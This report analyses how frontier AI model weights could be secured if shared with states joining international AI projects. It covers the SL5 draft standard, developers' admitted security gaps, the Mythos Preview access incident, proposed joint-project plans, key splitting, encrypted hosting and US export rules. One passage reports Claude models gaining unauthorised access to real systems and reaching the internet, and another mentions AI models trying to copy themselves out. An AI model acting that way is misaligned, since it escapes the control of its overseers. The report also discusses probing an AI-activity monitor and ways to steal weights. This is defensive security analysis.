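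The draft is looser than RAND's list on one point, how often staff are screened. SenL-5 staff are rescreened every 13 months, whereas RAND asks for extensive screening every six months at SL3, a much lower level. The draft adds intensive monitoring between screenings, which may make up for the difference, but an assessor using RAND's list would have to record a shortfall.

### The gaps its authors admit

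Suitable chips may not arrive in time. NVIDIA's Blackwell chips rely on the host computer's processor to isolate memory and verify code, and commercial chipmakers do not design against physical attack. Current chips also lack a defence against "composition attacks", in which an attacker combines permitted operations to leak data. Ascend-CC, a research design from 2024, has the chip check the order of operations. Another approach is to merge operations into larger blocks and verify each block in advance.

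Thiergart and colleagues call their five vetting grades the strongest feasible private imitation of government clearances, but doubt that they are strong enough. A company might need classified contracts, shared intelligence or new legislation to vet people well enough to guard against this attacker.

The draft requires data on every link between buildings to pass through two encryption devices in series, each from a different maker. It leaves open whether such a link can be secured against a state.

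No current method reliably detects incoming data that a skilled attacker has designed to corrupt a model. The draft therefore requires quarantine, screening and spending on research.

Under the draft standard, the organisation's own security chief or site manager certifies the building. The draft raises the question of whether this gives meaningful assurance compared with government accreditation. In a joint project, this rule would let each host state certify its own sites, so the members would have to replace it.

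### Why the target is 2028 or 2029

The task force wants developers to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to put it into effect within six months of deciding to. Most of the work has to come before that decision. Chip makers settle security features before a design goes to the factory, so a buyer who asks for them when the chip goes on sale is years too late. Constructing shielded buildings and vetting staff also take a long time.

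An entrant that waits for an invitation to start will be late for the same reason. Small states also have little influence over what chip makers design. They could buy chips with features that American companies had demanded, but only if the exporting government agreed.

Even 2028 may be too late for the models the standard is meant to protect. In *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, predicts that on the current path developers probably won't reach SL5 before AI can automate AI research. In its Frontier Safety Roadmap, Anthropic considers it plausible that its systems could fully automate or dramatically accelerate the work of top research teams as soon as early 2027. If that happens, such models will exist for at least a year before developers can protect them to SL5.

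### American specifications for foreign builders

The draft relies heavily on American government documents. A foreign state can read most of them but would need American permission for some of the equipment and services.

| Specification or service | What it governs | Availability to an outside state |
|---|---|---|
| NIST SP 800-53 and SP 800-161 | General security controls and supply chains | NIST publishes both |
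| ICD 705 and its technical specifications | Rooms for the most sensitive intelligence | American intelligence agencies publish them |
| CNSSI 1253 and CNSSI 7003 | Controls for national security systems; protected cables | A Defense Department agency hosts both |
| FIPS 140-3 | Encryption devices | NIST publishes it; it adopts international ISO standards |
| TEMPEST/1-92 and NSA 94-106 | Stray emissions and shielded enclosures | The draft links only to copies on unofficial sites |
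| NSA Type 1 encryption devices | Stronger encryption than FIPS 140-3 requires | For the American government and its contractors; others need its consent |
| Trusted Foundry programme | Chips from vetted suppliers | For American government contractors |

An entrant working from an unofficial copy can't be sure that it is building to the current text. The draft accepts commercial encryption devices that meet FIPS 140-3 Level 3 but leaves open whether they are good enough against an OC5 attacker. If they are not, an entrant's chance of passing would depend on whether Washington supplied better ones.

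Some allies already use equivalents of the American standards. Canada runs the validation programme for FIPS encryption devices jointly with NIST, and NATO has its own standard for stray emissions, SDIP-27, whose three levels broadly match the American ones. A NATO member with buildings that meet SDIP-27 could therefore show an assessor some relevant evidence. A state outside these arrangements would have to argue that its national rules are equivalent. The draft allows this for shielded racks, but does not yet define equivalent vetting for people who are not American citizens, who would make up nearly all of an entrant's staff in a joint project.

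### What a state has that a company lacks

A state can fill several of the gaps that worry Thiergart and colleagues. It can check applicants against police and intelligence records that no company may see, and its soldiers may already be close enough to a guarded site to answer an alarm in five minutes. It can also change the law. Thiergart and colleagues are unsure whether the monitoring they want is lawful for employers in California and Illinois. A national parliament could settle such a question for the state's own sites, if voters accepted the intrusion.

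Gekker and colleagues conclude that states pose threats that no single AI company can handle. They recommend that governments share classified intelligence, help vet staff and pay for protections that have no commercial return. Their highest priority is a national strategy to deter other states from stealing or sabotaging AI systems. Deterrence depends on the ability to retaliate, so it would do little to protect a small entrant from a major power unless the entrant's partners promised to respond on its behalf.

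Nevo proposes an American programme to reach SL5 that covers hardware, software, staff, facilities and support across all of them. A typical entrant state could supply vetted staff and guarded facilities itself, but it would depend on foreign companies for the chips and probably for much of the software. It would also have fewer engineers who know how to run a frontier model. Its staff and facilities would not protect the weights from the state itself.

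### Where the leading developers stand

Anthropic has said that it does not meet the bar against state attackers. It published its second Risk Report on 14 August 2026. According to a security blog's account of the report, rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the company designed its current protections to defend against criminal groups, hacktivists and corporate spies. They do not cover sophisticated insiders, or states that use chains of previously unknown software flaws. Anthropic added that no frontier developer currently meets that bar.

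On RAND's scale, this is roughly SL3 against outsiders and less than SL3 against insiders. Anthropic had narrowed the insider part of its security standard in May 2025. The standard had previously excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders" from the threats it covered. The revision excluded all sophisticated insiders and all insiders working for a state, and both groups would be a concern for a joint project.

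The August report lists ten security controls. Several resemble RAND's SL3 measures, including limits on outgoing data and a rule that two people must approve access to the weights. Anthropic attached caveats to six of the ten but redacted them, and rud.is notes that the public version does not identify which six. Publishing the caveats could help a thief, but without them a foreign government can't tell which controls to trust.

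Anthropic has also tried out the isolation that SL5 requires. In May 2026 it wrote that it doubted isolated networks were feasible within one or two years. By October, according to its roadmap, it had built prototype isolated environments and run workloads in them to measure the loss of productivity. The prototypes did not have matching physical security. Anthropic plans to run some models in isolated environments soon, which fits RAND's August 2026 finding that SL5 is already feasible for sites that only run models. Research under the same conditions is much harder. Anthropic also aims to complete most of a long list of security improvements by July 2027.

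A researcher from METR, an independent evaluator, spent three weeks early in 2026 attacking one part of these defences, the system that monitors AI activity inside Anthropic. The researcher found several new vulnerabilities, and Anthropic has fixed some of them, according to rud.is. Anthropic's oversight trust can demand an external audit of the risk reports but had not done so as of August, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026).

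The filter failure in that headline shows how self-certification can miss a problem. For eleven months, Anthropic's safeguards against biological weapons did not run on the platforms where contractors rate its models, and the setting that disabled them also disabled the logs that would have revealed the problem. Anthropic's first Risk Report, published in February 2026, did not consider those platforms. The failure did not expose weights, but a site manager who certifies a building under the SL5 draft could likewise overlook a whole part of the system.

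AI models have also acted as a kind of insider. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. The models reached the internet because of a misconfiguration in an outside company's test environment. No model stole weights, but SL5 has to prevent this kind of failure, in which operators mistakenly believe a network is isolated. Thiergart and colleagues count AI models that try to copy themselves out as insiders, but leave measures specific to such models for later versions.

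OpenAI's position is harder to judge. CSIS's *A Security Perspective on U.S. National Labs' AI Partnerships* notes that the company has reported breaches of its internal systems by intruders seeking details of its model designs. Anthropic's statement that no frontier developer can stop these attackers includes Google, but Anthropic is a competitor. The Institute for Security and Technology separately finds that current best practice at frontier developers does not reach SL5.

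### The Mythos Preview incident

SiliconANGLE (2026), citing Bloomberg, reports that the group that accessed Anthropic's Mythos Preview without permission in April 2026 came from a private online forum and got in on the day Anthropic announced a limited test release. One member worked for a contractor to Anthropic, according to Fortune (2026). The group guessed the model's location from details of Anthropic's past practices, which hackers had obtained from Mercor, a company that helps train AI models. The group then used the model regularly, though not for cyberattacks.

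Anthropic's August report describes an incident in the same month involving the same model. A few contractors at data-labelling companies exploited a flaw in a data collection platform and obtained an API key, a credential that lets software send queries to a model. They could access Mythos Preview for about two weeks. Anthropic learned of the access from an outside tip, contained it within 90 minutes and closed the route the same day. This is probably the incident in the press reports, although neither rud.is nor The Next Web makes the connection.

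By Anthropic's account, the incident did not expose the weights. The contractors could send queries and read answers, but the key did not give access to the machines that held the weights. The Next Web adds that nobody reached customer data or broke into the company's core networks.

The access could still have leaked some of the model's capabilities through distillation. Anthropic counts a distillation attack as successful if it collects roughly 10,000 or more transcripts and measurably improves the model trained on them at high-risk tasks. Several people with two weeks of access could plausibly have collected that many transcripts.

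An entrant with remote access would have its own contractors, and an outsider could get in through any of them. Anthropic reacted quickly, but only after a stranger alerted it. A founding member would therefore need to watch for unusual use itself rather than rely on the entrant to notice and report it.

### The delivery to Los Alamos

OpenAI has already moved frontier weights to a government site. In May 2025, an OpenAI representative arrived at Los Alamos with armed security and locked metal briefcases containing the weights of o3, for installation on the Venado supercomputer (Keating 2026, *What happened when they installed ChatGPT on a nuclear supercomputer*, Vox, quoted in *Teun van der Weij's Shortform*).

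Venado was not yet on a classified network when the weights arrived. Scientists first used the system for a wide range of research, and Los Alamos National Laboratory moved it to a secure network in August to support work on nuclear weapons. The laboratory had announced that plan in January 2025 and said that researchers from the Lawrence Livermore and Sandia laboratories would share the machine. The three laboratories could therefore use a single installation of the model, rather than each keeping a copy of the weights that could be stolen.

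The delivery shows that a company can hand over weights without sending them across a network, much as the SL5 draft requires for large transfers between enclaves. Los Alamos National Laboratory built Venado from 2,560 of NVIDIA's commercial Grace Hopper superchips, and commercial chip makers do not design against physical attack. The laboratory's guards, fences and cleared staff have to compensate by protecting the machine from an attacker with tools and time.

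In a transfer between states, those guards would work for the recipient. In *Strengthening America's AI leadership with the US National Laboratories*, OpenAI also promises that its researchers with security clearances will advise on safety. A founding member that sent weights abroad would need the entrant's permission to place its own people at the site.

CSIS also warns that if a spy broke into a nuclear laboratory only to steal a model, the victim could mistake the theft for an attempt to scout its nuclear systems and respond accordingly. An entrant that kept weights at its most secret military site would gain strong guards but run the same risk of a misunderstanding.

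### Whether an unmet bar is a refusal

If no developer can stop the most capable states, a founding member that demands SL5 before sharing a full copy of the weights is asking for security that its own companies can't demonstrate. An entrant could spend billions on shielded buildings and still fail, so it could reasonably see the offer as a refusal disguised as a technical requirement.

The SL5 effort gives this suspicion some support. The task force describes its mission as giving American AI companies the option of SL5, and the United States controls some of the equipment that would make passing easier. Zvi points out in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic also asks less of its own industry, since its recommendation for all developers names SL4. A founding member would have to explain why it required SL5 abroad but accepted SL4 at home.

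It could answer that the founding members' own copies already exist, while an entrant's copy is a new risk that they can still avoid. In support of this, Anthropic warns in its August report that the attack surface grows as new data centres come into use at providers whose security varies. A founding member without its own copy has no model at all, but an entrant without one can still use the model remotely, so the risk of giving it a full copy is justified only by what the copy adds to remote access. On this reasoning, a stricter test for later copies is consistent, even if the first copy would fail it.

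The strength of that answer depends on how well the founding members protect their own copies. If a founding member has a chance *p* of losing the weights in a year and an entrant has an independent chance *q*, the entrant adds (1 − *p*) × *q* to the overall risk. When *q* is 20% and *p* is 10%, the overall risk rises from 10% to 28%. When *p* is 60%, it rises only from 60% to 68%, because a thief would probably have taken the weights from the founding member anyway. In the second case, cutting the founding member's risk by ten points would lower the overall risk by eight points, while the same cut at the entrant would lower it by four.

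A founding member with poor security therefore has a weak case for demanding much better security from others, and would do more good by spending the money at home. Its case gets stronger as its own security improves. As of late 2026, the developers' own statements suggest that a determined major power could probably steal their weights, which supports the entrants' side of the argument.

It would be hard to argue that the standard is a disguised refusal if the founding members set a date by which their own copies of the weights must meet the same level, let the same assessors inspect them, and agreed to supply the restricted equipment to any entrant that reached the earlier stages. They could offer encrypted hosting in the meantime. If they refused all of this, an entrant would have good reason to treat the standard as a refusal.

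## Who would hold the weights in proposed joint AI projects

A joint project could avoid the dispute over SL5 by never giving the states that join a full copy of the weights. Published plans range from one building for the whole world to a licensed operator in every member state. None of the five plans below sets a security level that a state must reach before it receives weights.

### From a single building to a licence in each member state

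*Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) is the oldest and most centralised plan. It proposed a single facility with sole permission to develop advanced AI, while member states ban large training runs everywhere else. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do essentially all the economically useful work people do.) The models would run on specialised encrypted hardware disconnected from outside networks. Scientists would work in separate compartments, accept monitoring of their private lives and risk prison if they disclosed secrets. Member states would share in the results, such as medical discoveries, but would not receive weights. The paper suggests putting the site in a neutral country such as Singapore, which would keep the weights out of American and Chinese territory but give Singapore all the powers of a host state.

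Belfield would put the computing clusters of his allied project in the United States, where American national security agencies would run their security. Allies could use the finished model by sending queries to the central site. Alternatively, if security were good enough, the project could transfer the weights to a licensed company or public agency in each participating state, which could retrain the model and offer access to it at home. Belfield compares this to a central enrichment plant that ships uranium fuel to power stations under international inspection, and he wants an international AI agency to monitor the licensees for copying and dangerous retraining. Uranium is easier to track, however, because an inspector can weigh it and notice a shortage, whereas copying the weights leaves the originals in place.

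*What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), from the research organisation Forethought, proposes a project modelled on Intelsat, the intergovernmental body that ran early communications satellites. The nine founding members would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, which already share intelligence, and the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, which the chip industry depends on. Half the data centres would be in the United States and half in other founding states. The project would encrypt the weights and give each founder a part, so that unlocking them would require two-thirds of the founders. The leaders of every founding member would also have access to kill switches for the data centres. Both measures are meant to stop the United States from seizing the project once AGI exists. Forethought presents the plan as work in progress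 and would split the weights only "if technically feasible".

*A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* leaves the founders to decide who would hold the weights. They could license the models, run them centrally for members, release them openly or combine these options. An open release would make any security condition pointless. The paper discusses physical access as a risk to users. It recommends that members avoid relying on foreign-owned data centres, because the owner could tamper with the models or cut off the service, though it accepts that better hardware security may reduce this danger.

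*Building CERN for AI* (Petropoulos, Pataki et al., 2025), from the Brussels think tank Centre for Future Generations, has the clearest tiers of the proposed plans. Full members would have votes and access to the models in the upper security tier, while partial members would have access only to less sensitive work, such as products that run in the cloud. A member that passed on technology without permission could lose its votes, access or membership.

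### How the plans define good security

Belfield comes closest to setting a measurable condition. He writes that protection against determined states requires SL4 or SL5, and he wants the central cluster to withstand state espionage. He does not say which level a foreign licensee must reach or who would certify it. His main precedent, the F-35 fighter programme, has three tiers of membership, but they reflect how much each ally pays, its share of the technology and when it receives its aircraft.

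Forethought's draft treaty defines security by outcome rather than by level, counting a model as secure if nobody can steal it even through a state-level cyberattack. This is stricter than RAND's SL5, which requires only a plausible claim to stop most top-priority operations. It is also narrower, because it does not cover theft by other means, such as bribing an engineer or raiding the site. No auditor could prove that a site meets this standard, though finding a way in would prove that it doesn't.

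Hausenloy and colleagues, writing before RAND published its security levels, call for one of the most secure facilities on Earth. They list measures that an inspector could check, such as biometric locks and background checks, but do not say which attackers those measures must stop.

| Plan | Who would hold the weights | Security condition for a holder |
|---|---|---|
| Hausenloy and colleagues | One facility in a neutral country | A list of measures, with no level |
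| Belfield | Clusters in the United States, and possibly a licensee in each participating state | SL4 or SL5 named as necessary against states; no level set for licensees |
| Forethought | Data centres in founding states, with a part of the encrypted weights for each founder | "Very strong" security; theft impossible even by state-level cyberattack |
| *Blueprint* | For the founders to decide | None |
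| Petropoulos and colleagues | The project, licensed companies and possibly full members | Entry criteria left for later |

The last plan, by Petropoulos and colleagues, would tighten security over time by having the project agree in advance on AI capability thresholds that would trigger stronger protection, including security clearances and more centralised work. A joint project could apply the same idea to entrants by requiring a site accredited for one model to qualify again before it received a more dangerous one.

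### What each extra holder adds

The condition matters more as the number of holders grows. The table below shows this for holders with independent risks. Its percentages are illustrative because nobody has measured the real ones.

| Holders | Chance of at least one loss in a year | In five years |
|---|---|---|
| One at 2% | 2% | 10% |
| Five at 2% | 10% | 40% |
| Ten at 2% | 18% | 64% |
| Five at 2% and one at 20% | 28% | 80% |

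One holder with a 20% yearly risk adds as much risk as eleven holders at 2% each. Fifteen holders at 2% would have a combined yearly risk of 26%, slightly lower than that of the six in the last row. In practice, an assessor would struggle to tell a 2% site from a 20% site.

The risks are not independent if the holders buy the same chips or run the same security software. Suppose half of each holder's 2% risk comes from a flaw in shared equipment that would expose every site at once. With ten holders, the chance of at least one loss falls from 18% to about 10%, because the shared flaw counts once instead of ten times.

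However, sharing equipment also gives attackers reason to put much more effort into finding a flaw, because one flaw would open all ten sites and they could use it wherever staff are least likely to notice. If that effort raised the chance of a usable shared flaw from 1% to 10%, the total risk would rise to about 19%. No member could then bring the total below 10% by improving its own guards or vetting.

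Gekker and colleagues list supply-chain compromise among the threats that organisations cannot manage in isolation, and recommend that organisations share incident reports. One advantage of common equipment is that a member that discovers a flaw can warn all the others. Buying from ten different suppliers would not help much if a thief needed to defeat only one member, because he could choose the one with the worst supplier. Different suppliers help when a thief has to defeat several members at once, as he would if they had split a key between them.

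### Splitting a key among the founders

The newsletter edition of the same plan, Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI*, suggests a method called Shamir's secret sharing. It divides a secret among *n* holders so that any *k* of them can restore it. Each part is as large as the secret, so it would be impractical to split terabytes of weights this way. The project would encrypt the weights with a short key and split the key:

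1. A trusted machine chooses a random key and encrypts the weights with it.
2. The machine treats the key as a number and draws a random curve that crosses the vertical axis of a graph at that number. It chooses a type of curve that takes exactly *k* points to determine. For *k* = 2, this is a straight line.
3. It gives each member one point on the curve, then erases the key and the curve.
4. To unlock the weights, any *k* members combine their points, redraw the curve and read the key off the axis.

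For example, if the key is 7 and any two of three members must be able to restore it, the machine might use the line *y* = 7 + 4*x* and give the members the points (1, 11), (2, 15) and (3, 19). Any two members can work out that the line rises by 4 at each step and therefore crosses the *y*-axis at 7. A member with only (1, 11) learns nothing about the key, because a line through that point could cross the axis anywhere. Real systems use the same method, but with remainders after division by a very large prime number.

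Under Forethought's rule, six of the nine founders would have to combine their parts. If a thief had an independent 2% chance of stealing each part, his chance of getting at least six would be about five in a billion. But if all nine founders kept their parts in the same model of storage device, and the thief had a 1% chance of being able to break into that model, his overall chance would be at least 1%, so it would be well worth using different suppliers.

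The choice of *k* also determines how many founders it takes to block access. If unlocking the weights requires six of the nine founders, any four can keep them locked by refusing to take part. A lower threshold would make blocking harder but theft easier. Six founders could also unlock the weights without the United States, even though it would have 52% of the votes and could block a release under the project's voting rules. If the founders wanted the key to reflect that veto, they could first split it into two pieces that are both necessary, then give one to the United States and divide the other among the rest.

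This protection ends when the model starts running, because a chip needs the decrypted weights to do the multiplications that answer a query. Once six founders have supplied their parts of the key, anyone who controls the machines can copy the decrypted weights and will never need the key again. If the model were in daily service, its weights would stay decrypted around the clock. The kill switches could stop the project's machines but could not disable a copy that someone had already taken.

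Splitting the key also does not protect the weights during training, when they have to be readable, so the founders would have to trust the training site to keep no copy. It does not reduce the number of places where a thief could find the weights in use, either. Thiergart and colleagues require each weight enclave to occupy a single facility, so a project with data centres on several continents would run a separate decrypted copy in each. Secret sharing is best suited to backups, weights in transit and finished models that are waiting for approval.

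### Encrypted hosting for an entrant that cannot reach the top levels

With encrypted hosting, the founders would release the decryption key only to chips that hide it from the building's owner. They could then serve an entrant that cannot reach SL5, because the security of the weights would not depend entirely on the entrant's guards.

A founding member would first send the encrypted weights to the entrant's data centre. Each chip there would use a secret key installed at the factory to sign a description of itself and the program it was running, a step called attestation. If the signature was valid and the program was approved, the founding member would send the decryption key in a form that only that chip could open. The chip would decrypt the weights internally and output only the model's answers. If the chip erased the decryption key every week unless the founders renewed it, they could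 end access by letting the key expire.

The chip would need the protections the SL5 draft requires, such as encrypted links, signed code and a response to tampering. It would also have to keep the weights encrypted in its memory and run no program that could output them. Its identity key must stay secret, because a host with a copy could write software that imitates an approved chip and trick the founding member into sending that software the decryption key.

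Today's chips fall short of this against a determined state. Gekker and colleagues propose a purpose-built module, but they expect it to take several more years, and it would still not solve the problem of distillation.

In current systems, the hardware vendor manages the keys by default, which could leave an American company in control of an entrant's access. The project could instead split the renewal key among its members. If renewal required six of nine members, at least four would have to refuse before the entrant lost the model, so no single founder could switch it off in a dispute.

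Weights on a chip are hardest to protect from the state that hosts the machines, because it has unlimited time with them and can order the staff to help. According to *CloakLM* (2026), physical access can expose readable weights in a chip's memory even when confidential computing is on.

The host can also fail many times, because it needs only one success. Suppose an attempt to open a chip has a 1% chance of success and otherwise destroys the chip. A host that tried this on 100 of its 10,000 chips would have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. Chips also break down in normal use, so the founders could not treat every chip that stopped responding as evidence of an attack. They could demand that the host return each dead chip for examination and station their own staff at the site, but both measures would depend on the host's cooperation.

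Encrypted hosting is therefore most useful for an entrant that the founders trust but whose security they doubt. A foreign spy would have to get past the entrant's guards and then defeat the chip. With a 20% chance of the first and a 50% chance of the second, in the middle of RAND's 2024 range for a top-priority operation, the spy would succeed 10% of the time. If five other holders each had a 2% yearly risk of theft, adding this entrant would bring the yearly chance of at least one theft to about 19%, compared with 28% if the entrant held a readable copy. A host that wanted the weights for itself would only have to defeat the chip, and would have a 50% or greater chance of success.

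### More members without more copies

New members bring money, researchers and equipment. Petropoulos and colleagues estimate that their project would need €30–35 billion in its first three years, and Belfield expects that by 2030 the data centre for a frontier model could cost hundreds of billions of dollars. The *Blueprint* counts 87 of the 100 most-cited machine learning researchers as coming from or working in countries other than the United States and China. The United States also depends on companies in the Netherlands, Taiwan, South Korea and Japan to make advanced chips.

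Belfield argues that more members would make a project more legitimate and less threatening. Rivals would have less reason to fear a surprise attack, because one leader would struggle to win over several governments in secret. He ranks an allied project above a purely American one on five of seven criteria, including safety and the risk of misuse. On security, he ranks the American project first, the allied one second and private companies last.

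The other plans also accept that adding members makes secrecy harder. Forethought lists this among the disadvantages of an international project. Hausenloy and colleagues concede that inclusion may come at the direct expense of security, but cite the Manhattan Project as evidence that an effort involving 130,000 people can stay secret. Belfield, however, points to the Soviet spies in that project. One of the most important was Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist with British citizenship, but several others were American, so excluding the British would not have kept the bomb secret.

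The conflict is less severe if states can join the project without holding a copy of the weights. They can still pay, vote, supply chips and use the model. Hausenloy and colleagues propose a similar division, in which many states would join the ban on training outside the project but few would take part in the most advanced research. Knowledge is harder to restrict this way, because researchers take what they learn home with them.

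Keeping states out can also increase the number of frontier models that could be stolen, because excluded states may build their own. If three states each build one alone, and each has a 2% yearly risk of losing its weights, the chance that at least one loses them in a given year is about 6%. If they build one together and keep it at a single site with the same security, the chance is 2%. This only lowers the risk if members give up their own projects, so Forethought proposes requiring them to stop training frontier models outside the joint one. It also proposes giving cooperative non-members a share of the profits, partly to reduce their motive for theft.

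A member without a copy of the weights still depends on the states that have one. The *Blueprint* gives avoiding this dependence as its main reason for a partnership, and warns that states that supply AI can restrict the service or withhold their best models. Encrypted hosting with a split renewal key would offer some protection, but four founders acting together could still cut the entrant off. A state that finds this unacceptable will want a full copy, and the project will then have to decide how much security to require.

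## American rules on sending model weights abroad

A joint project that used American models or chips might need American permission to pass weights to an entrant, even if the project's own treaty allowed the transfer. In January 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that runs export controls, issued the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion. It was the first American rule to restrict the export of model weights, and it combined a list of favoured countries with a published security standard for data centres. BIS announced four months later that it would not enforce the framework, and it formally removed most of it in November 2026.

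### Three groups of countries

AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025) reproduces the text of the rule, which sorted countries into three groups. The favoured group consisted of the United States and 18 others: Australia, Belgium, Britain, Canada, Denmark, Finland, France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, New Zealand, Norway, South Korea, Spain, Sweden and Taiwan. The least favoured group consisted of Macau and the countries under an American arms embargo, including China and Russia. Every other country fell into a middle group.

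Favoured countries could buy advanced chips almost freely, while embargoed countries could buy almost none. Each country in the middle group had a cap for 2025 to 2027 equal to about 50,000 Nvidia H100 chips, according to Carnegie Endowment's *The Trump Administration May Be About to Repeal the AI Diffusion Rule* (2025). A government could double its cap by giving the United States formal assurances.

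The framework was stricter about weights. BIS would normally refuse any application to send controlled weights to an organisation if that organisation or its ultimate parent was headquartered outside the favoured group. Government assurances raised the chip cap but did not change this presumption of refusal.

### Which weights the framework controlled

The control applied only to closed models, whose developers have not published the weights. It used the amount of training computation as a stand-in for capability. The threshold of 10²⁶ operations came from President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, as Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule* points out.

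A second provision raised the threshold as open models improved. BIS exempted any closed model trained with less computation than a developer would need to match the best published model on widely used benchmarks. If matching that model took 3 × 10²⁶ operations, for example, a company could freely export a closed model trained with 2 × 10²⁶. This made sense because a state gains little from stealing a model weaker than one it can download.

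If algorithms had kept improving at their 2012 to 2023 pace, a developer could have needed only an eighth of the computation two years later to match a model trained at the fixed threshold. BIS would have had to keep lowering the threshold to cover equally capable models.

BIS also claimed authority over weights that foreign developers trained abroad, and over later fine-tuned or compressed versions, if the data centre used for training contained advanced chips under American export control. A project that trained its own model in Europe on Nvidia chips would therefore have needed an American licence, or an exception, to give an entrant a copy.

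The framework still let approved data centre operators sell queries to foreign customers. It also let foreign staff work with controlled weights if they were permanent employees of a company from a favoured country. They needed this exemption because American law treats showing controlled technology to a foreigner as an export to that person's country.

### Conditions on the country and on the building

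A company could send controlled weights without applying for a licence if the recipient met three sets of conditions.

| Condition | Attached to | Could a middle-group company meet it? |
|---|---|---|
| Headquarters of the recipient and its ultimate parent in a favoured country | Country of ownership | No, unless a company from a favoured country bought it |
| Storage outside Macau and the embargoed countries | Country of location | Yes |
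| Secure buildings and networks, limits on output, vetted staff | Facility | Yes |

Suppose two companies, one with its head office in France and the other in Poland, ran identical data centres in Warsaw, and both met every security condition. The French company could receive the weights without a licence. The Polish company would have to apply for one because of where its head office is, and BIS would presumably refuse even if the company improved its security.

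Either way, the weights would be in Poland, within reach of the Polish police and courts. The facility conditions dealt with this risk only briefly, by requiring operators to have procedures for preventing the seizure of chips.

The building had to meet FedRAMP High requirements, the strictest in the programme that approves commercial cloud services for the American government. BIS added nine controls from the NIST catalogue, including tests that involve attempts to get past the physical entrances. The server area could not have windows, and the site needed either a constant guard patrol or an intrusion alarm with a 15-minute response.

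Operators had to keep the weights on devices that no other organisation used, and limit every connection to the rate its legitimate purpose required. If a connection was fast enough to transmit the weights within six months, it could offer only a narrow, reviewed interface, such as one for sending queries. For a one-terabyte model, this rule applied to any connection faster than about 63 kilobytes a second. RAND's suggested SL4 limit for an entire installation is one-fortieth of that rate.

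Staff vetting focused on ties to China and the other embargoed countries. Operators had to exclude anyone who had worked for those countries' governments, armed forces or intelligence services. They also needed a general insider-threat programme, which was the main safeguard against employees who stole for money or for some other state. These measures resemble parts of RAND's SL3, but the rules did not require the separate, tightly isolated installation that RAND prescribes at SL4, so a compliant site could still have been vulnerable to a leading intelligence service.

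### How operators would have proved compliance

BIS offered two kinds of advance approval to data centre operators that wanted large numbers of chips. A company from a favoured country could get a universal approval, which let it build almost anywhere outside the embargoed group. It could place at most 25% of its AI computing power outside the favoured countries, and at most 7% in any one of those other countries. A company from a middle-group country could get a national approval for one country at a time, which capped its chips and required an agreement between its government and Washington.

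A middle-group company with a national approval still could not store controlled weights in its home country in a data centre that it both owned and ran. BIS was willing to let such a company have tens of thousands of chips based on its security, but not the weights of the most capable closed models.

Applicants certified that they would follow the security guidelines. An independent assessor then had to confirm every year that the site met the controls based on the NIST catalogue. The assessor had to be accredited by FedRAMP and to have successfully certified a cloud provider at the High grade. The assessor did not have to confirm the output limits or staff vetting, which depended on the operator's own certification and on any checks BIS chose to make. Operators kept records for five years and reported their chips twice a year. BIS could inspect records and sites, and could withdraw approval.

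BIS did not have to approve a site that received only model weights. A favoured company could receive them at any site that met the security conditions, so BIS might not have examined the site before they arrived. A joint project that followed the same approach would discover some security failures only after the weights had arrived.

### The case for the framework and the objections

According to the framework's official preamble, reproduced in FR Tracker's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), the government controlled weights because American agencies had concluded that advanced models could help others build weapons of mass destruction, carry out cyberattacks, improve their military intelligence and conduct mass surveillance. The same models could bring large benefits if approved organisations ran them under secure conditions.

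The Carnegie Endowment describes the framework as a compromise between controlling the technology, promoting American exports and gaining leverage over undecided states. It argues for tiers partly because, without them, officials would have to negotiate dozens of separate deals and decide thousands of licence applications. The Biden administration took months to help broker one deal between Microsoft and the Emirati company G42, and failed to reach a broader agreement with the Emirati government. Smugglers also evade controls on a few countries at a time by moving to the next country.

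Industry objected to the burden the framework imposed. Nextgov's *Commerce rescinds Biden-era AI export controls* (2025) reports that Nvidia opposed the framework from the start. In April 2025 seven Republican senators asked the Commerce Secretary to withdraw it, arguing that it constrained American companies and would push other countries to buy cheap Chinese substitutes or develop their own technology.

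India and Israel, both in the middle group, complained about their exclusion from the favoured group, which also left out Poland, Portugal, Switzerland and much of Eastern Europe. The Carnegie Endowment criticises the framework for lacking a stated way for a country to move up, and warns that it looked like a permanent exclusion of poorer countries. Carnegie recommends telling governments that promotion is possible, but leaving the exact reforms unspecified to preserve American bargaining power. That advice suits a trade negotiation better than a security standard, because a state that must spend years on buildings and vetting needs to know the requirements before it starts.

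On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, BIS announced that it would rescind the framework and told its staff not to enforce it, according to Reed Smith (2025). The agency said the rule was too complex and bureaucratic and would likely hold back American innovation. The senators, Nvidia and the excluded governments were mainly worried about chips and markets, so their objections are weak evidence that the security conditions for weights were wrong or unworkable. Companies did not have to meet those conditions until January 2026, so nobody found out how many sites could have met them.

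### What still restricts weights

The formal repeal of the AI Diffusion Rule took effect on 19 November 2026. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) confirms that it removed the export classification for model weights. Gayed's investment newsletter article *Commerce Repealed the AI Diffusion Rule (91 FR 74970)* (2026) also lists the removal of the worldwide licence requirement for weights, the claim over weights trained abroad and the definition of "model weights". The repeal also removed the security standard for approved data centres.

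The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) kept or added several controls on chips. Sellers now need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, unless the recipient is an American company or its subsidiary. They also need one if they know a data centre will provide significant computing power to companies from China, Macau or other embargoed countries. The threshold is equivalent to about 760 H100s. Its *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) presents the data centre rule as a way to stop these companies from renting chips they are not allowed to buy, and does not mention weights.

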